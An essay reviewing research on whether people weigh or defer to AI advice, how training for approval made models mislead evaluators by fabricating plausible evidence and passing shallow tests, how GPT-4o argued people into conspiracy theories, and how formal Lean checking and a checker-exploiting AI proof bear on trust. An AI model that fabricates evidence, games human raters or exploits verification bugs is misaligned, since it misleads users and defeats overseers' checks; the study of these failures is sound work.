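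But a careful reader who already knew the reasons on both sides shouldn't have been swayed so easily by a bare recommendation. The recommendation must have had some effect of its own. People may have deferred to it, or it may have made them think harder about the reasons on one side, which they then found convincing. In the second case they were still reasoning for themselves, but the recommendation determined which reasons they focused on.

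There is also some evidence that participants had something to learn. Those who read the good reasons were more likely to report that AdviceAI had raised considerations they hadn't thought of and had made them rethink their answers. But a consideration can be new without being important, and "you could spend the $100 on your education" probably wouldn't change many minds. A better test would use a reason that was new and important, such as that the uncle has already given away his old computer because he was counting on this one.

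An experiment about investing has the same limitation. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. The employees then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommended portfolios carried over into the employees' final ones. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference, but the employees already had the information the AI system had used, a table of each product's past returns and risks.

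People care about a model's reasons at least when choosing which advisor to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people the replies of three AI advisors to everyday dilemmas and asked which advisor they would rather consult. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an advisor that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. People who chose it must have considered more than its recommendation. But they were only choosing whom to ask, and someone can like an advisor's reasons without changing their mind because of them.

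### What happens when a model has to argue without facts

Conspiracy theories make a better test, because a model can often give believers information they don't have. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 then tried to change their minds over three rounds of chat. In the standard version, average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100.

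For 129 of the 1,290 participants in this experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to make clear that the theory was false without using evidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. Their belief in the theory fell by only 3.8 points. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

No other change to the conversation had a detectable effect. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told GPT-4 to inform people rather than persuade them, and by 13.8 when they told it to be brief, which halved the number of words. It fell by 9.1 points when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Each of these groups was small, so the experiment could have missed differences of several points.

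So the model's verdict without reasons had about a third of the full effect, compared with roughly 70% in the laptop study (6.9 points out of about 10). Even a third may be too high, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4 replaced the facts it couldn't use with other material. It told more stories and drew more analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This may have irritated some believers, and simply telling them the theory was false might have worked better.

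PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports similar evidence from elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power over voters when researchers prevented the chatbots from using facts and evidence.

If believers were mainly deferring to AI, their trust in it should also matter. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that each step up a seven-point scale of trust added only about 2 points to the effect, which was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Boissin and colleagues, in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), found that people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who thought they were talking to an AI.

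The most likely explanation for the contrast with the moral dilemmas is that people respond to what is new to them. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked already knows that most experts disagree, so hearing it from a chatbot adds little. But they may not know that a horizontal rod held out the astronauts' flag, one of the facts the model supplied. In the laptop case, the reasons are familiar and only the recommendation is new. People who said they had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else, which counts against this explanation, but they may not have heard these particular arguments.

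Attention could also matter. In a reply published by Temple Law School, Rand suggests that facts and evidence work best when people are paying attention, and that persuading inattentive people takes other methods. People who have just explained a belief they care about are probably more engaged than people answering a stranger's question about a laptop. Money can make people more careful too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were more likely to override an AI's advice when they were paid for accuracy.

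So people can respond to a model's reasons, at least when the reasons are informative. But they can do this without checking them. Each standard conversation contained about 26 factual claims. A participant who gave up the moon-landing theory after reading about the rod had weighed a reason, but the new belief probably still depended on GPT-4's word that there was a rod.

### Who the reader thinks is arguing

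Asking people to judge the reasoning itself avoids this problem, because readers can see a fallacy in the text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half contained a fallacy. One of these argued that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because this tradition had saved many lives. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers varied what they told participants about the author.

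| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. Readers who thought a person was mainly responsible therefore rated good reasoning only about half a point higher than bad reasoning, while the others rated it well over a point higher. They also finished the study about three minutes faster on average and were just as confident in their ratings.

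This helps explain why the named advisor made so little difference in the moral dilemmas. Most of the advice there was at least passable, and the label on a comment mattered only when the reasoning was bad. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

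People who knew an argument came from a model noticed fallacies about as well as people who saw no label, which is fairly encouraging. But Nahar and colleagues had just explained what fallacies are and asked participants to look for them, and chatbot users get no such preparation. The results are more worrying when someone presents a model's argument as their own, because a colleague who would have spotted the flaw in a chatbot's answer may miss it in an email from a person they know.

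### When a belief only looks argued

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the laptop, reads its reasons for taking the $300, and takes the money. If he accepted the recommendation because it seemed good enough, he is in no better position than someone who received only the recommendation. If the model gives the same advice to nearly everyone who hints that they want the money, its recommendation is almost no evidence that he made the right choice, however good its reasons are.

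He probably won't realise he deferred. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that in an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said ChatGPT's statements had not influenced their answers, although the statements had. The man with the laptop can quote four reasons, so he will think they convinced him. If he then learns how developers train chatbots, he will see no need to reconsider. Someone who received a one-word answer would know they had relied on the model's judgement. A model's reasons can therefore protect a belief from a debunking argument that should have defeated it.

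The man can still correct this by going back to the four sentences and weighing them against his promise, whereas someone who had only the recommendation would first have to find the reasons.

Deference also affects how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose five members of a school board each ask the same chatbot whether to close a small school, and all come to the meeting persuaded that it should close. Their agreement is some evidence that the chatbot's reasons are good if each member weighed them, since any of the five could have spotted a flaw. But if they all deferred, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the chatbot's recommendation.

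## Does finding an argument convincing mean much if the model was trained to convince?

Some readers weigh a model's reasons rather than defer to it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her office job and retrain as a nurse. It argues that she should, and after thinking over each point, she is convinced. She may have read nothing false, but the chatbot's training favoured arguments that people like her accept, whether or not the arguments were good. If a bad argument for retraining would have convinced her just as easily, she has learned very little from being convinced by this one.

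Her reaction has a likelihood ratio, just as a model's assertion does:

P(she is convinced | the conclusion is true) / P(she is convinced | the conclusion is false)

Training a model for approval tends to raise both the chance that a reader is convinced by a sound argument and the chance that she is convinced by a flawed one. It raises the second whenever raters can't see what is wrong with an argument. As the two chances get closer, her being convinced becomes worthless as evidence that the argument is sound.

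### Evidence about your own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is on a given question. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Christensen imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that ruins most people's reasoning about logic puzzles but leaves them feeling normal. He drinks a coffee while reading the consent form, and the experimenters give him a practice puzzle in which all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull, but the experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

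His answer is correct, because if Ferdinand were a bull, he would be fierce, which would make him a fierce bull. Yet Christensen thinks he should become much less confident, since most people who take the drug are just as sure of wrong answers. The news about the coffee gives him a reason to doubt that he can currently tell good logic from bad, even though it doesn't make the logic any worse.

This is why a reader who distrusts her own reaction to a model's argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. She can grant that the argument may be sound, but she doubts her ability to tell whether it is.

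Another philosopher, Adam Elga, suggested in a 2007 paper on disagreement that people should decide how far to trust their judgement on a question by asking, before they think it through, how likely they are to get it right. The woman with the office job could ask, before she opens the reply, how often a chatbot's argument for a bad career move would convince her. If bad moves would convince her nearly as often as good ones, the reply shouldn't change her mind much, however compelling it seems.

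Training a model to convince changes which arguments reach the reader, and this can make the reader's judgment less reliable, just as impairing their brain would. Similarly, a student who usually gets 90% of exam questions right will do worse if the examiner keeps only the questions that earlier students got wrong. The student is as able as before, but the 90% record no longer predicts their score.

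Some philosophers, such as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, doubt that higher-order evidence can take away the support that good reasoning provides. Perhaps someone who has followed a sound argument stays justified, even after hearing about the coffee. But this doesn't help a reader much, because she can't tell from feeling convinced whether the argument she followed was sound.

### Why a clear argument feels finished

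C. Thi Nguyen's 2021 paper "The Seductions of Clarity" explains how the sense of having understood can mislead people. Nobody can investigate everything, so people keep thinking while they are confused and stop when things feel clear. That feeling of clarity usually comes from real understanding, but it can also be produced without understanding, and people then stop inquiring too soon. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain many events with one simple idea, and the scores and rankings that institutions use.

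Training for approval could teach a model to convince without anyone intending it. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about a career change. One describes two conflicting considerations and leaves the rater still thinking. The other gives four tidy reasons for going ahead. If raters tend to prefer the tidy reply even when the question is hard, the model will learn to write tidily about hard questions, and a tidy answer will become a poorer sign that the question is settled.

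### Three minutes with a story, ten with a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two models that are small and old by current standards, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

One model answered questions about passages of nearly 4,000 words, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the model was right. These judges could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write and run tests.

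The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other came from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. Programs earned a reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

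| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, but the models were correct hardly more often. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general preferences. The last two columns show false positive rates, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase.

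Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds versus 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained version, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

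Training changed the arguments themselves. Before training, the reading model would sometimes start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or quote obviously irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued more consistently for its wrong answers and fabricated more plausible evidence. In one case, an evaluator agreed with its answer because of economic statistics it had made up. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to depend more on tests. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four tests they had written, but it failed nearly three quarters of the tests in the full set.

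The researchers also tried to catch the trained model by examining its internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

### What a reader's acceptance was worth

To calculate how much evidence an evaluator's acceptance provides, we also need to know how often evaluators accepted correct answers. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 80% both before and after training. Using the top row of the table, the likelihood ratio of acceptance is

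before training: 80 / 41.0 = 1.95

after training: 80 / 65.1 = 1.23

A reader who starts at even odds and finds the argument convincing should therefore be 66% confident in the answer before training, but only 55% after it. Even if readers accepted every correct answer after training, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.54, which would justify 61% confidence.

The 80% is probably too high. After this training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs, which is worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were correct, evaluators must have accepted only about 48% of those. That would mean they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. This estimate is rough, because the false positive rate comes from a subset of the questions and the scoring counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, but it doesn't support relying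 on readers' impressions.

The result depended heavily on the reward. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because the model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well, and many evaluators chose "I'm not sure". So a model can also become more accurate without becoming more convincing.

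### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found that, during training, the reading model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They had GPT-4o check these extracts, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the questions. The reward models were not given the passage at all. So the reading model mostly couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

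They then reran the training with the general preferences, a newer model and the whole passage, and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from giving the models the full text.

In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers defended cutting long inputs as common practice outside the richest laboratories. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because human raters often can't check a long source in the time they have.

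The critics are right that the experiment can't show how much ordinary training misleads people on questions where the model and the raters have the relevant facts. But they didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the training that produced the 41.0% and 65.1% figures. On the programming task, where the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, they would be somewhat surprised if their criticisms explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users.

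The original setup is a fair model of a different situation, where a rater has to judge an argument without the facts that would settle it. People who rate advice about marriages and careers are often in that position.

The 72% figure also shows why a false positive rate has to be read with care. Suppose a model produces 1,000 arguments, 400 of them for wrong answers, and a reader accepts all the good ones but catches 380 of the bad ones. Training on her verdicts then removes those 380. If good arguments replace them, only 20 bad ones remain, and 98% of what she accepts is right. If bad arguments that she can't catch replace them, there are still 400 bad ones, and only 60% of what she accepts is right. Her false positive rate is 100% in both cases, because she catches none of the remaining bad arguments.

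She also finds every argument convincing in both cases, so she could learn which case she is in only from the model's record on questions someone else has checked. If the record is good, she may be entitled to 98% confidence, but then she is relying on the model's reliability, just as she would if she took its word.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories provide another way to test how well people judge arguments, because the same model can argue for or against the same kind of claim. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is another version of the paper in which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories with mostly true statements. This version describes more fully what happened when nobody told the model to be truthful.

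In one experiment, researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards and had 1,092 Americans talk to it about a theory they were unsure of. Belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour and ended 99% sure. The results were similar when another 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o.

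In the first of these experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). They felt they had learned more from the model that argued for the conspiracy, and they didn't think it was more biased. Costello and colleagues point out that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that defended those theories seemed to be on their side. A model trained for approval has the same advantage whenever it defends what a user already half believes.

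Very large changes of mind were a somewhat better guide to the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy and in 8% of those who heard the case for one. If we treat the sceptical side as the true one, a change that large has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who was equally likely to hear either side, and whose belief moved that far, should therefore be only 67% confident that it moved toward the truth.

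The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the model argued for a conspiracy, participants learned that it had misled them, then had a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. But participants moved a long way in one direction and then further in the other within a single session, which doesn't suggest that they were judging the evidence very independently.

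### Better than champion debaters

People learn how much weight to give a persuasive argument mainly by arguing with other people. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that this experience may be a poor guide to arguments from models. The study compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, in a total of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, and had spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

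The researchers then coached the debaters, partly by showing them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in these studies did better than the AI's average.

The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, with replies of about 55 words instead of nearly 300. Listeners then rated its arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100. That may have been reasonable, because a longer reply can contain more good reasons. But the researchers also suggest that people may judge the strength of a case by the number of arguments for it. That is fairly sensible with a human speaker, since someone who can produce thirty relevant facts in a conversation has probably studied the subject. A model can produce as many in a few seconds for almost any position, so the number of facts is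 a much weaker sign that the position is right.

Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the AI persuaders' original 12.9-point effect remained among people who took part in the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Do all arguments lose their force?

The worry might extend beyond arguments that a reader knows a model wrote. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that the difficulties of training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Deller thinks that if highly persuasive AI-generated arguments become common, they will undermine our warrant for beliefs we form through argument. The result would be "pervasive undercutting defeat", in which people lose their grounds for many beliefs without learning that any are false.

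Super-persuasive AI could make even human-written arguments weaker evidence if readers can't tell who wrote them. Suppose arguments for true conclusions convince a reader 80% of the time, whoever wrote them. Arguments for false conclusions convince her 20% of the time if a person wrote them and 80% of the time if a super-persuasive AI did. If she starts at even odds and knows that a person wrote an argument, being convinced should make her 80% confident in its conclusion. But if half of the arguments she reads come from the AI and she can't tell which, arguments for false conclusions convince her 50% of the time. Her confidence should then be only 80/(80 + 50), or about 62%, even when a person wrote the argument. If only one argument in ten came from the AI, she could still be about 75% confident.

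How pervasive the defeat would be depends on how common these arguments become, whether readers can recognise them, and whether the AI is much more persuasive than it is truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was clearly more persuasive than people, but not yet by the enormous margin Deller expects. At human speed, it only matched the most persuasive people.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. Such suspicion helps only if it falls more heavily on bad arguments. If the reading evaluators had been half as likely to accept any answer, they would have accepted 40% of correct answers instead of 80%, and about 33% of wrong ones instead of 65%. The likelihood ratio of their acceptance would still have been 1.23.

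In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna thinks that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments against raising taxes, and they become less confident that taxes should rise, McKenna sees nothing irrational in the change, because the person has responded to new evidence. Many arguments contain empirical claims that a reader can check only by judging the source. But people also lie and make mistakes, and McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI-generated arguments less than human ones.

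This is a good answer to the claim that being persuaded by a machine is irrational in itself, but it works less well against the argument from training. McKenna assumes that the people who deploy the AI want to offer genuine arguments, but raters may have rewarded bad arguments by mistake even if the developer meant well. A reader's confidence should depend on how much more often she accepts a model's good arguments than its bad ones, rather than on whether models are worse than people on average. She might accept good and bad arguments at similar rates even if the model is usually right.

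McKenna also expects people to resist, because they naturally look for signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. The draft relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, in which AI was about as persuasive as people. In the later contest with expert persuaders, listeners could barely tell which partners were making things up.

McKenna is more concerned about who supplies the arguments. A model will argue for almost any side, like the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for whatever they wanted. A few companies could dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", because only they can build such models, and so determine which arguments most people hear. Someone could then judge every argument they hear correctly and still have a distorted view of the issue.

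Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, argues that if false arguments are as convincing as true ones, the correct response is to ignore how convincing they are and keep the view you started with. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that experts reject. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so his own sense of being convinced was no use on this subject.

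Anyone with a chatbot can repeat this test by asking for the best case on each side, in separate conversations. Someone who finds both cases compelling has learned that their being convinced by either one is weak evidence that it is right. The test is less useful when only one side convinces them, because the model may have argued better for the side that raters happened to like.

Alexander recognises that ignoring arguments has a drawback. People who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become cranks, but they are also the ones who notice when a belief everybody holds is wrong. He would ignore arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. In those fields he goes back to relying on testimony, such as that of archaeology professors. Someone who has already stopped trusting a chatbot's testimony would have to rely on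 another source's.

### Feeling convinced and checking the steps

A defender of the model's arguments can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that Christensen's drug, Velikovsky's book and the three-minute judgements all involve people who felt convinced. A reader who multiplies 23 by 89 to check a factorisation isn't relying on that feeling. If she gets one multiplication in a hundred wrong, her acceptance of a factorisation still has a likelihood ratio of about 99, however the model was trained.

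The same applies to longer arguments if she can confirm each step. She doesn't have to be infallible, because if she misses 1% of errors and they fall at random, any given error has a 1% chance of getting past her. The training matters again if it has concentrated the errors in steps that people skip, such as sentences beginning with "clearly".

Many checks fall somewhere between feeling convinced and confirming every step. The student programmers ran the code, but after the model was trained they still accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs. They mostly wrote a few simple tests, while the full set averaged 34 per problem. The model had learned to pass a couple of simple tests, so the students were looking where training had already removed the errors. Similarly, a reader who checks a model's arithmetic and spelling has probably covered the things that raters caught, and would do better to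 look at what a hurried rater would have skipped.

Checking properly also takes time. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passages in the reading task, and the evaluators had three. The questions were answerable, since other people without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers. But few people spend 15 minutes checking one answer from a chatbot, and the evaluators had advantages that most users lack. They had practised the task, knew the answer might be wrong, had the source in front of them, and earned more for being right.

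Readers can fully confirm some short calculations, quotations from a document they have open, and small programs with thorough tests. Formal proofs and debates between models may extend the list. Most advice can be only partly confirmed. The woman who is thinking of becoming a nurse can look up the fees, the starting salary and the length of the course. Whether the change is worth several years of lower income is a judgement about her own life. Once she has the facts, she can test the chatbot's view only by asking herself whether she agrees, which is much what raters did when they chose the reply they preferred.

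## Which checks work without relying on the model or on the reader's impression?

Mathematicians have long expected a proof to convince people who have no particular reason to trust its author. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls this property transferability, meaning that another expert can become convinced of the theorem from the steps on the page and what experts already know. Don Fallis, whose work Easwaran was answering, explains in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that this expert then doesn't have to rely on the author's testimony.

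Easwaran wanted to explain why mathematicians accept proofs that are long, have gaps or rely partly on computers, but generally refuse probabilistic proofs, even when the chance of error is tiny. Hamami's *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) describes one example, the Miller-Rabin test for primes. To test a number n, a computer picks smaller numbers at random and does a calculation with each that may prove n is composite. If n is composite, the chance that k random picks all fail to prove it is below 1/4^k, which is less than one in a million for ten picks.

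Suppose someone publishes ten picks that failed to expose n as composite. Readers can repeat the calculations, but they can't tell whether the author picked the ten at random or tried thousands and kept the ones that gave the desired result. The choice matters because a composite number such as 2,047 passes this test when the pick is 2 but fails when it is 3. So the published calculations are good evidence only for someone who trusts the author's account of how the numbers were chosen.

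Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that on any suitable definition such arguments are transferable too. A reader with a computer can pick ten new numbers and no longer has to rely on the author's honesty. Fallis agrees that mathematicians have collective goals that affect their methods, but doubts that transferability explains why they completely reject probabilistic proofs. Whoever is right about mathematicians, if checking a model's work involves choosing what to test, the check is much more useful when the reader chooses.

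### Proofs that nobody can read through

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer had to check well over a thousand cases, far more than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see that it works, but now they were relying partly on the empirical claim that a computer had run correctly.

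Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them named Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he announces that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself, and the others are so impressed by his record that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

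Tyler Burge took a more generous view in a 1998 paper on computer proof. He had argued earlier that people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. He extended this to computers, so a mathematician who reads a machine's result could be justified in believing the theorem without first collecting evidence about the machine. On this view the belief can count as a priori, meaning its justification doesn't come from observation.

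Burge's entitlement lapses when there is a stronger reason for doubt, and training a model for approval can be such a reason. So neither philosopher's view gives us much reason to believe a language model that outputs "I have checked all the cases". Appel and Haken's computer ran a program that people had written to check the cases in their proof. The language model is more like Simon, who would need a very good record before we could rely on his word.

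### What Lean checks

A proof assistant lets mathematicians believe a machine-written proof without trusting whatever wrote it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally use software. The four-colour theorem and other results now have formal proofs.

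Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's programming language, and Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a random search, so neither persuasive writing nor the author's reputation affects the result.

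For years, formal proofs took too much work for most mathematics. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI has quickly changed this. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had generated in 11 days.

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they think it means. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example where it doesn't. Someone asks for a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd and gets a theorem named "primes_are_odd" about any number p that is prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so the theorem is true but empty, and Lean accepts its proof.

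Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, discusses several mismatches between papers and their Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 out of 290 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have taken the main theorem on trust without realizing it.

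A statement can also be too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant is the part of the job "that still has to be human".

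### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of these other points have a real part of exactly one half. This matters because their positions govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's Claude models. It was 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

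The statement was the easiest part to check, because Alpöge and Claude hadn't written it. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, when Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that every complex number s at which zeta is zero, other than the negative even integers and the point 1, has real part 1/2. It fits on two lines, but it is correct only if Mathlib defines zeta correctly. The evidence for that definition also predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* includes proofs that the defined function has properties mathematicians already knew, such as the value π²/6 at the point 2. A wrongly defined function would probably lack them.

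Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude hadn't added the conclusion as an extra assumption. Three separately written checkers accepted the proof, one of them after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model produced the proof. Readers don't have to rely on his results, though, because the files are public and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the work.

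The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers isolated the library's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge had proved. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. The communities declared full confidence that the proof is correct.

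Nobody had to trust Claude for any of this, because how Anthropic trained it and whether it tends to flatter people have no bearing on whether the proof is correct. But the proof isn't transferable in the ordinary sense, because no expert could become convinced by reading it. People who believe the theorem on this basis are relying on the checking programs, the computers and the volunteers who ran them.

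De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling this a proof. They think proofs are special because they provide "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem, which they can do only if they are intelligible and shareable. Their complaint is fair about what mathematicians have gained so far, since most of them want to know why a theorem is true, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The reader now trusts a checker that many people can inspect and run instead of trusting the proof's author, and this is what matters for the debunking argument.

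### When the checker is wrong

Training that rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof also rewards exploiting the checker's faults, just as training for approval rewards an argument that fools a rater. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. The proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

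In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical of independent proof checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared keeping a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

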